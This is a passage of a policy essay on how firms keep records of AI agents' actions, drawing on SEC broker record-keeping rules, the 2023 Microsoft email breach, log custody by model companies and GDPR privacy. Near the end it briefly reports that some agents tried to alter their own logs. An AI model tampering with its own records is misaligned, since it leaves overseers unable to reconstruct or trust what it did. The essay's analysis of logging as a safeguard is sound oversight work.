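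Claude Code offers a better test. Before August, the Compliance API returned no transcripts of its sessions at all. Since then it has returned them for sessions on users' computers but not for those in the cloud. If records matter, firms with strict record-keeping duties should have shifted towards local sessions, compared with firms that have no such duties. A researcher could measure the change in each group and subtract one from the other. These figures are invented:

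| Share of Claude Code sessions in the cloud | July | November | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms with strict record-keeping duties | 20% | 15% | −5 points |
| Other firms | 30% | 35% | +5 points |

In this example, cloud use fell by 10 percentage points among the regulated firms relative to the others. That would suggest the lack of a cloud transcript discouraged the regulated firms. If both groups had changed by the same amount, the lack of a transcript would have had no visible effect.

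The comparison is valid only if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. They might not have if, for example, banks became more worried about cloud security in September for an unrelated reason. Looking at several months before August would show whether the groups had been moving together. The researcher could also check whether the change was larger at firms that had switched on the Compliance API, since the others gained no transcripts.

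The study would need weekly counts of local and cloud sessions for each organisation, along with its industry, its Compliance API setting and the typical length of its tasks. Task length matters because a firm that starts giving agents longer jobs may move them to the cloud regardless of logging. Anthropic probably has most of this information and could publish totals without revealing what anyone wrote. Customers can already count their own Cowork sessions in a similar way, because the Compliance API labels local and cloud sessions differently.

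Session counts would still not show why an administrator chose a setting. Researchers could survey administrators, but respondents may name compliance because it sounds responsible, and a survey from a company that sells logging tools would have the same problem as MintMCP's blog post. Offering administrators a series of choices between agents that differ in only a few ways would be more informative. One choice might be between a hosted agent with no transcript and a local agent with a six-year transcript, at the same price. Another might give both agents the same transcript but let only the hosted one work overnight. Their answers would show how much convenience they would give up for a better record.

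## What did record-keeping rules do to finance?

AI agents are too new to show how firms adapt to record-keeping duties over decades, but American brokerages have had such duties since the 1930s, as Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, pointed out in Journal of Accountancy's *SEC Modernizes Recordkeeping Rules*. Brokers have since had to apply those duties to microfilm, email and private text messages. The SEC also required a single database of orders in US stocks and options, and brokers started reporting to it eight years later.

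### From microfilm to unalterable disks

Rule 17a-4 sets out which records a broker must preserve, for how long and in what form. From 1970, brokers could use microfilm as well as paper. Computer files created a new problem because someone could change one without leaving a trace.

The SEC's answer was storage that nobody could rewrite. Brokerages had asked for permission to store records electronically through their trade body, the Securities Industry Association, and Computerworld's *Financial firms seek revision* notes the irony that this request led to a requirement they later wanted to escape. The SEC's staff allowed optical disks from 1993. The permanent version, the SEC's *Reporting Requirements for Brokers or Dealers* (1997), accepted any digital storage that met a set of conditions, including these:

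- The system kept records in a form that nobody could overwrite or erase, known as "write once, read many", or WORM.
- It checked automatically that it had recorded each item accurately.
- The broker stored a duplicate separately and indexed both copies.
- The broker could show who had entered each record and who had made any changes.
- An outside party had access to the records and promised in writing to download them for the SEC if the broker failed to.

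That last promise is called the third-party access undertaking. Brokers also had to keep current, or place in escrow, the technical information needed to read the files. The SEC wanted to be able to read a broker's records even if the broker had closed, refused to cooperate with an investigation or indexed its disks badly.

The 1997 document also covered email. Brokers had to keep a message if its content related to their "business as such", whether it went to a customer or a colleague. People were still arguing over that phrase in 2026.

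The SEC tried not to favour any technology, but according to KMWorld's *SEC rule changes*, its conditions in effect limited brokers to optical storage. Later, so few vendors still sold write-once devices that many brokerages were running systems with no technical support, according to an analyst quoted in Computerworld. The SEC loosened its reading of the rule in 2003, when it accepted ordinary storage with built-in hardware and software locks, and again in 2019, when it accepted software locks alone.

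### A copy kept only for the regulator

Some brokers ended up with two record systems. Staff used one every day, and it changed with each trade. The other held fixed snapshots and existed only to satisfy Rule 17a-4. The SEC's *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) describes this arrangement but does not report how many firms had it.

Examiners seldom looked at the second, write-once system. The investment firm Fidelity told the SEC that write-once records were hard to search, so examiners asked for extracts from the live system instead. The SEC agreed that its staff usually requested the write-once copy only when they suspected that someone had changed a record.

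Even if nobody reads the copy, a broker who knows it exists has less reason to falsify the live version. But this protection was expensive, and in 2022 the SEC gave brokers a second option. A system can now let people alter or delete records if it can recreate the original and keeps a time-stamped history of every change, which the SEC calls an audit trail. Brokers can meet this requirement with the system they already use for business, so they no longer need a separate one.

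The SEC estimated the costs as follows.

| System | To build | To maintain each year |
|---|---|---|
| Large broker, unalterable storage | $10 million | $1.2 million |
| Large broker, audit trail | $1 million | $120,000 |
| Small broker, audit trail | $100,000 | $12,000 |

The $10 million figure came from trade associations petitioning for the change, so it may be too high. The other figures are even rougher, since the SEC reasoned mainly that an audit trail would cost much less. It expected only about 100 firms to build a new system. Most large brokers already had software they could adapt, and most small ones would carry on as before.

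The earlier comparison between building a logging system and renting one assumed a fixed cost of $150,000 a year for building. The SEC's estimate for a small broker comes to about $40,000 a year, including a backup system and with the building costs spread over five years. With the other invented prices unchanged, building would become cheaper than renting at roughly 390,000 runs a year instead of 1.6 million. The small brokerage with the AI agent, at 12,000 runs a year, would still rent. The SEC's figure also covers only storage, so the firm would have to pay separately to capture what the agent did.

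Commissioner Hester Peirce doubted that the audit-trail option would age better than WORM. FTF News reported her fear that "audit trail is to 2022 what WORM was to 1997". She said she would have preferred to set an objective and let firms choose how to meet it. In response to similar comments, the SEC said that a duty to have "appropriate systems and controls" would be hard to test. An examiner can test an audit trail by picking a changed record and asking for the original.

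Both arguments apply to logs of AI agents. A log format that a regulator required in 2026 might be obsolete by 2030, while a general duty to keep adequate records would leave each firm to decide what was adequate. The SEC compromised by specifying a result that an examiner can check. An equivalent rule for agents might let an examiner pick an action from last March and require the firm to show who authorised it.

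### Did the rule create an archiving industry?

Rule 17a-4 almost certainly created demand for specialist archives, since brokers had no other use for some of the systems they bought. Software companies developed products to meet the rule's write-once condition, and one company that wrote to the SEC about the 2022 changes had named itself 17a-4, LLC. The size of this market without the rule is much harder to estimate, because firms also archive email for lawsuits and their own investigations.

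The SEC's burden estimates give a sense of the labour involved, though they contain little information about what firms bought. According to the SEC's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request; Extension* (2025), about 3,298 brokers each spend an average of 254 hours a year, or about five hours a week, preserving records under the rule. Storage costs the average broker about $5,000 a year.

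The 254 hours exclude a provision on customers' account records, which applies to about 2,424 brokers with retail customers. The SEC estimates that this provision takes them 3.9 million hours a year, or 1,623 hours each. A typical retail broker would therefore spend about 1,877 hours a year on the whole rule, slightly more than one full-time employee works.

These numbers are all estimates rather than direct measurements. The SEC (2019) had already used the same average of 254 hours when there were 3,764 brokers and before it introduced the audit-trail option, so the estimate would not have reflected any change in the true figure since then.

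The rule also required any outside company that kept a broker's records to promise the SEC that it would hand over copies. Cloud companies objected that they could not promise this, because they supplied the machines while the broker controlled the files. SIFMA, the trade group that succeeded the Securities Industry Association, says that many providers refuse to sign such a promise and that this has deterred brokers from adopting more secure cloud services (Gibson Dunn, *SIFMA Asks the SEC to Significantly Reduce Recordkeeping Obligations*, 2025).

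In 2022 the SEC allowed cloud companies to give a weaker undertaking, in which they promise to help regulators within their ability and not to obstruct them. The SEC estimated that about 500 brokers, or one in seven, already kept records with cloud companies and would need this undertaking, and that they used only five companies in total. So some brokers had moved to the cloud despite the old wording. SIFMA may be right that more would have moved without the old wording, but the claim comes from a group that wants the undertaking abolished.

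### What the storage rules would mean for an agent's log

Cloud companies can use the weaker promise only if the broker can reach its own records without the company's help. They can't use it if the broker has to ask them to transfer or decrypt the files. The model companies' encrypted reasoning blocks would fail this test, because only the model company can read them. If brokers had to keep these blocks as records, the model company would have to give the older, stronger promise to produce copies itself.

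The brokerage is better off with a transcript it can download at any time. But Anthropic's six-year retention for Enterprise customers would not be enough by itself, because the brokerage would still need a backup and storage that met the write-once or audit-trail condition. This helps explain why archives designed for SEC rules connect to Anthropic's Compliance API. The brokerage could run its agent in one company's cloud and keep the official record in another's.

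The SEC's 2022 audit-trail rule does not always require a record of who made a change, and this matters more for agents than for people. The first draft would have required systems to name the individual behind every change. A commenter pointed out that the actor is often an automated process, and the final version requires a name only "if applicable". If an agent edited a client's file, the trail would have to show the edit and its time, but not necessarily the adviser who had set the agent to work.

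The audit trail also covers only final records. The SEC gives the example of a broker's daily list of trades, which software may update hundreds of times before the market closes. The broker has to protect the finished list but can discard earlier versions. This is sensible for a list of trades, but the same approach applied to the brokerage's agent would protect the final email and none of the steps that led to it. In Nian and colleagues' terms, Rule 17a-4 does much more for the integrity of evidence than for its coverage.

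### Text messages and $2.2 billion in penalties

Brokers could archive only what passed through systems they controlled. By the late 2010s, many of their staff were also discussing business over WhatsApp and text on their own phones, which the SEC calls off-channel communications. When SEC investigators asked for these messages, firms often could not produce them.

The first of the large cases ended in December 2021, when JPMorgan's brokerage arm agreed to pay the SEC $125 million. The firm had already banned business messages on personal apps, but the SEC found that employees, including managers responsible for enforcing the ban, had ignored it for years.

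More settlements followed until 2024, on substantially similar terms, according to *SEC Off-Channel Communications Settlements* by Cook, who is FINRA's president, and Ruppert. SIFMA counts nearly 100 settlements and more than $2.2 billion in penalties, according to The Daily Upside's *Should the SEC Ease the Communications Rule?*.

Firms responded with stricter discipline, approved messaging apps, and software that copies texts from work phones into an archive. Many of the settlements also required them to hire consultants to review their policies on personal devices. Approved apps remove one motive for breaking the rule, because advisers can text clients who prefer it and still leave a record.

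There is little public evidence on whether staff then complied. The cases are good evidence that a written ban is not enough. The later fall in cases is weak evidence of compliance, because the SEC's priorities changed at about the same time. An approved app records only the messages sent through it, so a firm could check compliance by asking a sample of clients for the messages they had received from its advisers and counting how many were in its archive.

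### Records without proof of harm

The industry mainly objects that firms paid enormous sums for missing records when nobody had shown that a customer lost money. AltsWire's *SIFMA Urges SEC to Modernize Off-Channel Communications Rules* reports that SEC commissioners themselves noted that the cases were mostly about records rather than underlying misconduct. SIFMA describes the approach as strict liability, under which a firm can be at fault for losing a single message, however hard it tried to keep everything. The Investment Company Institute, which represents investment funds, called the penalties for asset managers "vastly disproportionate" in *SEC Should Adapt Off-Channel Communications Rules for 21st Century* (May 2026).

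The SEC's earlier defence was that it cannot examine firms or investigate fraud without records. Gensler described record-keeping as vital to the agency's work as "the cop on the beat". This answers part of the objection well. If an adviser's texts are lost, the best evidence of whether the adviser misled a client is lost too, and a regulator that penalised only proven harm would reward the firms that had lost the most records. But the defence doesn't justify any particular size of penalty, because a fine large enough to make firms keep records can still be out of proportion to the risk from losing a trivial message.

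The same dispute could easily arise over agents. If the brokerage had no log of the run that exposed the brother's balance, it could say that one email was the only known harm. The brother could reply that nobody could know the full harm without the log, which might have shown the agent opening fifty other families' files.

### A change of course since 2025

In January 2025, the SEC settled with another group of firms on terms that Cook and Ruppert describe as significantly less burdensome. Firms that had settled earlier asked for the same terms, and the SEC refused. Enforcement slowed considerably under its new chair, Paul Atkins, who called the earlier handling of these cases "not the way a regulator should act", according to AltsWire.

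In October 2025 SIFMA asked Atkins to rewrite the rules. SIFMA's *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules* argues that the settlements had exposed how hard the existing duties were to meet. The proposal would:

- limit brokers' duty to written messages to customers or among registered staff that deal with the substance of the firm's securities business
- exclude what people enter into AI tools and what the tools produce, along with AI summaries of meetings, emojis and scheduling notes
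- protect a firm that had reasonable policies, even if it lost a particular message
- abolish the undertaking that cloud companies and other outside record-keepers have to give

SIFMA says firms would still have to supervise their staff, but each could decide how. The exclusion for AI would end the argument over whether prompts are records, and firms would not have to keep them. The table applies Gibson Dunn's summary of the proposal to the brokerage's run.

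| Event | Rule 17a-4 now | SIFMA's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Client complains by email | Keep | Unclear; the summary mentions only messages sent to customers |
| Adviser instructs the agent | Unsettled | No duty |
| Agent opens two client files | Probably no duty | No duty |
| Permission check blocks the sale | Probably no duty | No duty |
| Adviser approves the $60 refund | Payment goes in the daily ledger; approval unsettled | Payment goes in the daily ledger; no clear duty for the approval |
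| Agent emails the client | Keep | Probably keep, though the text is also an AI output |

Under the proposal, a brokerage could lawfully keep almost no record of what happened between the complaint and the reply. It might choose to keep more to protect itself or to show that it supervised the agent. The proposal would also weaken any incentive Rule 17a-4 gives brokerages to use agents with good logs, whether hosted or local.

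Atkins confirmed in February 2026 that the SEC was working on new rules for off-channel messages, according to *Regulatory Update* on an archiving company's blog (Cruz, 2026). The agency then put two proposals on its agenda for October (ThinkAdvisor, *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?*, 2026). One would clarify what "business as such" means for brokers, and the other would revise the record-keeping rule for investment advisers (Proskauer, *SEC 2026 Agenda*). The SEC labels both "deregulatory" (Sidley, *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking*).

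Neither proposal seems to have appeared by early December. Agencies often miss the dates on these agendas, so the delay may mean nothing. Even after publication, the SEC would have to take comments and vote again before the law changed. Until then, brokers must keep messages about their "business as such", however they interpret that phrase.

### One database for the whole market

Under Rule 17a-4, each broker keeps its own records, which makes an event involving hundreds of firms hard to investigate. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by nearly 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within minutes. American regulators took almost five months to publish their account of this "flash crash". The data they needed was spread across the separate systems of exchanges and brokers, in different formats and with no common way to identify a customer.

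In 2012 the SEC adopted Rule 613, which ordered the stock exchanges and FINRA to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a central database of orders in US stocks and options. Despite its name, it is quite different from the audit trail in Rule 17a-4. Brokers and exchanges report when they receive an order, change it, pass it on, cancel it or carry it out. They synchronise their clocks and use common identifiers so that the database can link their reports. If a pension fund's order goes from one broker to a second and then to two exchanges, a regulator can see the four firms' reports as one history.

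The work took far longer than planned. The SEC approved a detailed design only in 2016, the exchanges replaced their first contractor in 2019, and brokers began reporting in 2020, ten years after the crash. Running costs were above $200 million a year by 2023, compared with at most about $55 million in the 2016 plan, and much of that went to Amazon for cloud computing.

Exchanges and brokers disagreed over who should pay. In 2023 the SEC approved a formula that split the fees among the buyer's broker, the seller's broker and the exchange, but let exchanges pass their share on to brokers. The American Securities Association, a trade group, and the trading firm Citadel Securities challenged it. In July 2025 a federal appeals court set the formula aside because the SEC had not justified letting exchanges shift the whole cost and had relied on an outdated economic analysis.

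The other dispute was over customers' personal data. The original plan would have put names, addresses, dates of birth and Social Security numbers in the same system as their trades. Critics feared that hackers would steal the data and that the government would be able to watch the investments of millions of people it did not suspect of anything. Investors sued on that ground in 2024. Supporters replied that regulators need to link one person's trades across brokers, because a manipulator can easily spread orders among several.

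The SEC gradually agreed to collect less personal data. In 2020 it let brokers replace Social Security numbers with coded identifiers, and in February 2025 it stopped requiring names, addresses and birth years for most American individuals. Regulators can still follow one coded customer across firms, but they have to ask a broker who the person is. This protects customers' privacy better but slows investigations. The database was still collecting orders at the end of 2025, and the industry still disagreed about who should pay for it.

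A similar division might work for agents. Firms could report coded events to a central body and keep the names and contents in their own records. In the brokerage's case, the central record could show that an agent had read two clients' files and then emailed one of them, without including anybody's balance. Choosing the fields would be harder than it was for the stock market, because an order has a price, a size and a time, whereas an agent might do almost anything its tools allow. The brokerage's run would not have appeared in the Consolidated Audit Trail, since the blocked sale never became an order.

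### How far the comparison holds

Finance gives good support to the prediction that a firm liable for missing records will favour ways of using AI agents that it can record. Brokers tried to move their staff's texts with clients into apps that made copies, rather than stop the texting. A brokerage today might forbid advisers to use agents through personal subscriptions, which give the firm no transcript, and pay for a business plan that provides one. Some advisers would probably still use their own accounts, as JPMorgan's managers used their own phones.

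But a channel can be easy to capture without being hosted. Brokers report to the Consolidated Audit Trail from their own trading systems, and nobody had to move trading to the central database to record it. Anthropic did something similar when it began to keep transcripts of agents that run on customers' laptops. Financial rules have seldom determined where people work. The clearest exception is the third-party undertaking, which applied to where brokers stored their records and, if SIFMA is right, kept some of them out of the cloud.

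The comparison between finance and AI agents is weakest on enforcement. Brokers need a licence, examiners visit them, and the SEC can fine them heavily for a missing message. Most companies that use agents have no regulator with comparable powers over their logs. A software firm may badly want a record if its coding agent deletes a customer's database, but it will weigh the cost of keeping one against its expected losses rather than a possible $125 million fine. It could reasonably decide to keep far fewer records than a bank does.

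People and agents also evade records in different ways. The bankers in the off-channel cases switched to another app, and their employers could not easily inspect their private phones. An agent normally uses the tools and accounts its deployer has given it, so a firm can block most unrecorded channels in advance. But an agent with access to its own log may try to change it, as some of OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Write-once storage and audit trails guard against such tampering wherever the agent runs.

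## Who gains control when a few firms hold the records?

Write-once storage can stop anyone from altering a log, but the firm that stores the log still usually decides which events to record, who can read them, what access costs, how long the entries last, and whether a customer can take them elsewhere. A model company that hosts agents for thousands of customers has these powers over all their records. Cloud email provides the best-documented example of the consequences.

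### A breach that most victims could not investigate

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into mailboxes on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. They had obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to forge the digital tokens that prove a user has logged in. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, counted 22 affected organisations and more than 500 personal accounts in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

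The State Department noticed the break-in, which Microsoft had missed. The department's security staff had written an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", for unusual entries in a log of who had opened which mailboxes. Microsoft supplied this log only with a premium licence, which few if any of the other victims had bought.

The Commerce Department was one of the victims without premium logging. Microsoft first told the department that the hackers had taken data on 21 June, but logs that Microsoft provided later showed them getting in on 6 June. Microsoft then switched on premium logging for the department but could not supply the log for earlier weeks because it had never collected one. The department also asked for the logs Microsoft kept for its own security teams and received only part of them. British investigators also struggled to verify what Microsoft told them about earlier activity.

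Before any of the victims knew about the attack, Microsoft's pricing had therefore determined which of them could investigate it, and paying afterwards did not help. The same could happen to a brokerage that turns on Anthropic's Compliance API only after a client complains.

Customers also depended on how long Microsoft kept their logs. According to the research firm Directions on Microsoft (2023), Microsoft was telling customers to check logs as far back as April 2021. By the time Microsoft gave this advice, customers with a mid-priced licence could see back only to June 2023, and those with the top licence only to September 2022. Only top-licence customers who had set up their logging before April 2021, or customers who had been copying their logs to another system since then, would have logs for the whole period.

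In July 2023 Microsoft promised its standard customers the email-access log and more than 30 other types of log data at no extra cost, and doubled their default retention period to 180 days. It kept longer storage and automated transfer to other tools as premium features, according to its *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility*. Redmondmag's *Microsoft Purview Audit Standard Perks May Not Arrive Until 2024* (2023) quoted a security specialist as saying that standard customers would not get the email-access log until September 2024.

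The Board recommended that cloud companies log all access to customers' business data, including access by the companies themselves, and give customers those logs free for at least six months.

Free logs might not have exposed the attack sooner. The Board heard that few organisations studied the email-access log closely and that smaller ones would struggle to. The State Department's alert drew on three years of experience with suspicious access to its mailboxes. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2025), later published a guide to using the new logs. But once the Commerce Department knew about the attack, a free log would at least have let it reconstruct what the hackers did.

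### Which AI subscriptions include a record?

AI companies also reserve their better records for larger customers. Anthropic's *What is the Enterprise plan?* lists audit logs, the Compliance API and control over retention among the features that Enterprise adds to Team, the cheaper plan for organisations. OpenAI says its equivalent, the Compliance Platform, is available to Enterprise and education customers.

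| Plan | Audit log | Access to what users and the AI wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Team | No | Owner can export chats in bulk |
| Claude Enterprise | Yes | Chats and many agent transcripts, through the Compliance API |
| Claude Platform, for building agents | Administrative and file events | Not through the Compliance API |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | Yes | Logs and metadata, through the Compliance Platform |
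| Other ChatGPT plans | No Compliance Platform | No Compliance Platform |

Anthropic sets a minimum of 20 seats for an Enterprise plan bought online and 50 for one bought through its sales team. A brokerage with five advisers would have to pay for at least 15 seats it did not need. Anthropic bills all use of the models separately from the seat fee.

Even then, the brokerage would learn little from the audit log alone. Anthropic's *Access audit logs* lists events such as signing in, uploading a file, and creating or deleting a conversation, but the log excludes the titles and contents of chats. The log could show that the adviser had started a conversation at 10:02. The brokerage would need the transcript to find out that the agent had opened the brother's file.

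A firm on the Team plan can build some of this itself. CodeNote's *How to Get Audit Logs on Claude Team Plan*, a developer's blog post, suggests collecting telemetry from Claude Code and Cowork, routing requests through a gateway that copies every prompt and answer, and monitoring the web app with a browser extension. Some of the software is free, but someone has to run it. The post advises regulated firms to consider Enterprise instead, but that plan is a poor fit for a regulated firm with five employees.

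Charging for records is reasonable in itself. A transcript of a long run takes more storage than a note that someone opened a mailbox, and a bank that wants six years of transcripts should probably pay more than a shop that wants a month. But a firm usually learns it needs a record only after something goes wrong, so a fairer arrangement might include a basic record of each agent's actions and approvals in every business plan and charge for long storage and analysis.

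### Reading the record and moving it

Anthropic's *Access the Compliance API* says that only one person at an Enterprise customer, the Primary Owner, can switch on the Compliance API. If the brokerage's Primary Owner is its head of technology, the compliance officer has to ask them to switch it on before Anthropic starts keeping transcripts of agents on advisers' laptops.

Customers may also want to know when the model company itself reads their data. Anthropic's *Access Transparency* describes a service that shows some customers when this happens. A test version also records each event in a signed, append-only log that customers can verify independently of the systems that run Claude. The service covers prompts and answers sent through Anthropic's main API or Claude Code, but excludes Cowork, Enterprise seats in the Claude apps, and any product that does not qualify for zero data retention,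 such as Claude Managed Agents. A brokerage that ran its own agent loop could therefore use the service to check on Anthropic, but it would lose that check if it left the whole agent to Anthropic. This coverage falls short of the Board's recommendation on cloud companies' own access.

Enterprise customers have more control over how long records last because they can set their own retention period. By default, according to Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ*, Anthropic keeps chats and files indefinitely unless a user deletes them. An export of the audit log covers only the past 180 days, so a firm that wants a longer history from these exports has to save each one.

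Customers can also take copies of the records elsewhere. OpenAI's *New tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* describes exports as log files that cannot be changed once written, each covering a set period. Customers can send Anthropic's transcripts to dozens of outside products, but the companies that receive them are not always smaller. One product Anthropic lists is Microsoft Purview, the service at the centre of the 2023 logging dispute.

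Switching suppliers can still cause problems when the brokerage has copies of its records. A new supplier may record different events in a different format, so an investigator could struggle to compare this year's runs with last year's. The copies also lack any events the old supplier never recorded, and the brokerage cannot read the encrypted blocks of reasoning.

A customer can reduce this dependence by collecting prompts and answers through telemetry, but Anthropic recommends retrieving them through its Compliance API. A customer that does so gets a simpler system but relies on Anthropic's copy.

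### If tools accept only certified agents

So far, customers have chosen who holds their records by choosing a product. Chan and colleagues warn that companies that supply tools to agents could take away much of that choice. They suggest these companies could encourage better record-keeping by refusing agents that lack an identifier from a trusted deployer. For example, a bank might accept payment requests only from agents whose operators had agreed to keep logs.

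The rule would be sensible for one bank, but its effect changes if most banks, payment services and booking sites adopt it. The brokerage might build an agent with excellent logs and still be unable to use it to pay a refund, because no bank recognised the brokerage as a trusted deployer. It would then face strong pressure to switch to a platform that banks did recognise. Chan and colleagues point out that such a platform might log far more than necessary, or serve some users badly, such as people who need an agent in a less common language. If only a few platforms qualified, a fault in one could affect a large part of the economy.

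They propose several ways to reduce this risk:

- **Voluntary standards** would let firms find out where records are useful before lawmakers fix the requirements. They would not expose malicious users, who could ignore them.
- **Open-source identifiers** would let people attach a recognised identifier to an agent they run themselves. The model is Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that gives websites free security certificates automatically.
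- **Narrower requirements** would apply only to risky tools, such as scientific services that handle pathogens, or only to businesses above a certain size.
- **Credit in legal disputes** would reduce the liability of users who kept good records, instead of shutting out those who did not.

Let's Encrypt is a good model for proving identity but a weaker one for proving that records exist. A program can quickly check whether someone controls a web address, but it cannot easily check whether a brokerage keeps complete logs and will still have them in three years. Banks that want that assurance need someone to inspect the brokerage, and a large platform can spread the cost of an inspection over many more customers than a small one can.

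Limiting the requirement to risky tools would exempt most agents, so it seems the most effective protection against concentration. It might not help the brokerage, though, because moving money is one of the first activities a regulator would call risky.

### Do compliance duties concentrate markets?

Some evidence comes from privacy law. The EU began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in May 2018. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. One week after enforcement began, the websites were using 15% fewer of these suppliers for visitors in the EU, and the supplier market had become 17% more concentrated.

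Concentration rose as use fell because websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers. Suppose one large supplier serves 60 websites and three small ones serve 20 each. If the large supplier loses 3 customers and each small one loses 5, total use falls by 15%, from 120 to 102, but the large supplier's share rises from 50% to 56%.

The increase came mainly from suppliers that used personal data and from the larger relative shares of companies owned by Google and Facebook. It did not come from websites asking visitors for consent. Johnson and colleagues found that the overall changes had disappeared by the end of 2018, but that they lasted longer in advertising, the category that regulators examined most closely.

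Agent logs often contain personal data, which the suppliers that gained share under the GDPR also handled. A nervous compliance officer might choose a well-known platform, assuming regulators would trust it. If the GDPR is a guide, this effect would be strongest in closely supervised industries such as finance.

But websites could respond to the GDPR by doing without a supplier, while a firm that must keep logs needs somewhere to store them. A logging duty could therefore create business for small specialists, as record-keeping rules did for archive vendors in finance. A website can add or remove an advertising tool fairly easily, but a firm with years of transcripts on one platform has more reason to stay, so any concentration among agent platforms might last longer than seven months. Concentration is a reasonable worry given the study, but its results can't be used to predict how large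 the effect would be for agents.

### When the model company holds the evidence

After the 2023 breach, Microsoft's customers wanted to know how the hackers had obtained the signing key. In a blog post on 6 September, Microsoft said the key had probably leaked through a crash dump, a snapshot of a program's memory taken when the program fails. Microsoft soon realised that it had never found a crash dump containing the key. It told the Board this in November but did not correct the post until 12 March 2024, after the Board had repeatedly asked about its plans to do so.

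Microsoft told the Cyber Safety Review Board that the errors in its published account were "not material". The Board disagreed, because customers who believed Microsoft had found the cause could not properly judge whether its service was safe. Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key, and it lacked the logs to find out. The Board thanked Microsoft for its full cooperation and did not accuse it of falsifying evidence. But Microsoft controlled the evidence and the timing of the correction, and an accurate account was more embarrassing than the one it had published.

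A model company could face the same conflict over an agent's mistake. The brokerage's agent may have revealed the brother's balance because the model confused two accounts, which would be the model company's fault, or because the brokerage's instructions told it to describe every account in the family, which would be the brokerage's. The model's reasoning might help show which happened, but the brokerage cannot read it. The model company could protect itself without altering anything. It could release a short summary, take months to answer, or say that it no longer had the text, and the brokerage would have no way to check.

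Model companies also have good reasons to be candid. They need accurate records to fix their models, and a customer who catches them in a false statement may leave. But a dispute over one email would put much less pressure on them to open their files than a public incident like the one at Hugging Face would.

Giving the only copy to the brokerage would create a different conflict of interest, since the brokerage may want to blame the model or play down the harm to the client's brother. If both firms hold copies, neither can quietly drop an event that the other has recorded. An independent custodian could provide a similar check. The brokerage could also require the model company, by contract, to preserve all records of a run after a complaint, disclose any gaps, and promptly correct false statements. The Board recommended that last duty for every cloud company.

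### Advantages of having few custodians

A few custodians can be easier to regulate than many. CISA's director said the agency had worked with Microsoft for more than a year before the company agreed to widen access to its logs for customers worldwide. According to CISA, Microsoft also agreed to turn the new logs on automatically for federal agencies, whichever licence they had. No agency could have negotiated separately with every organisation that ran its own email server. The SEC could also inspect the few cloud companies that store brokers' records more easily than the hundreds of brokers that use them.

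This works only if regulators are willing to pressure the firms that hold the records. A government that depends on a company for its email may hesitate to punish it, and customers with few alternatives cannot easily leave. Concentration also makes each failure bigger. With a single key and a flaw in Microsoft's software, the hackers could open essentially any Exchange Online mailbox in the world.

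Hosting also gives small firms records they would probably never have built themselves. This is a strong argument for hosting, but also against limiting the useful records to customers who buy at least 20 seats.

Companies that hold many customers' records can also find patterns that no single customer could see. Once Microsoft had cancelled the stolen key, any further attempt to use it had to come from the hackers, so Microsoft could search the whole service for those attempts. Only Microsoft could identify most of the victims. Similarly, if the brokerage reported its email, a model company could search for other firms whose agents had opened a relative's file and then disclosed its contents. It might find a fault in the model that each firm had mistaken for an isolated error.

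But Microsoft began its search only because the State Department had called. The department had a detailed log of its own mailboxes and knew what normal use looked like, and its staff followed up an alert that had given false alarms before. A custodian that withholds detailed records from customers, or charges more for them than they can afford, therefore loses some of the people most likely to notice a problem.

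## What happens to the privacy of the people recorded?

The State Department caught the 2023 hackers because it kept a detailed log of who had opened which mailboxes, but that log also covered the department's own staff. A good record of an AI agent's work has the same drawback and covers more people: the worker who gave the instruction, the customers whose files the agent opened, and anybody else who appears in those files.

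### What an agent's log reveals

A chat log mostly contains what a person chose to type. If the adviser had asked a chatbot to explain the loss, she would probably have pasted in the client's holdings and nothing about the brother. But the agent chose which files to open, and a full transcript includes whatever it found in them. Chan and colleagues note that a deployer may choose not to store an agent's inputs, out of respect for users' privacy.

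A firm that leaves content out of its telemetry still exports some personal information. According to Anthropic, Cowork's telemetry always includes users' email addresses, the paths of the folders they connect, and error messages from the model's interface. A path such as "Clients/Weber/Divorce 2026" is enough to reveal the divorce, and an error message can repeat part of the request that caused it. Anthropic suggests filtering these details out at the server that receives the telemetry, which a firm can do only if it knows they are there. Some older versions of the desktop app also send the text of prompts and replies unless an administrator turns this off.

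If the firm turns on tool details, the telemetry also includes the exact commands the agent ran. Programmers sometimes put a database password in a command, and anyone who can read the log could use that password. An agent that sorts an inbox leaves a record containing many messages from people who have never heard of the agent.

The log also records how the worker behaves. At the brokerage, the agent requested the refund at 10:03:20 and the adviser approved it 42 seconds later, at 10:04:02. One such delay means little, but a year of log entries would show when she starts work, how long she spends on each decision and how often she rejects the agent's requests. Her employer has a good reason to want those figures, because an adviser who approves everything in two seconds isn't supervising the agent. It could also use them to rank her against her colleagues.

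### A duty to keep and a duty to delete

If the brokerage has a Frankfurt office and the client and her brother live in Germany, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the log because it contains information about identifiable people.

The brokerage first needs a legal ground for storing the brother's data. A legal obligation is one such ground under the GDPR, but only if it comes from EU law or the law of a member state, so the American Rule 17a-4 doesn't qualify. The EU AI Act's logging articles don't apply, because this agent is not high-risk. EU financial rules require the brokerage to keep some communications with clients, but for the rest of the log it would probably have to rely on its "legitimate interests" and weigh them against the brother's.

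A firm that logs personal data must state a purpose and keep to it. If it stores the log to investigate mistakes, it can't freely use the same log to set advisers' bonuses.

The GDPR also limits how much the firm can keep. To show that the agent opened the brother's file, an investigator needs the time, the file's reference number and the name of the person whose authority the agent used, but not the balance. Showing that the email disclosed the balance, however, requires the text of the email.

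The brokerage must delete personal data once it no longer needs it, and the brother can ask for deletion sooner. It may refuse if EU or German law requires it to keep the records, or if it needs them for a legal claim. If he has complained about the email, the brokerage can therefore keep the evidence while the dispute lasts.

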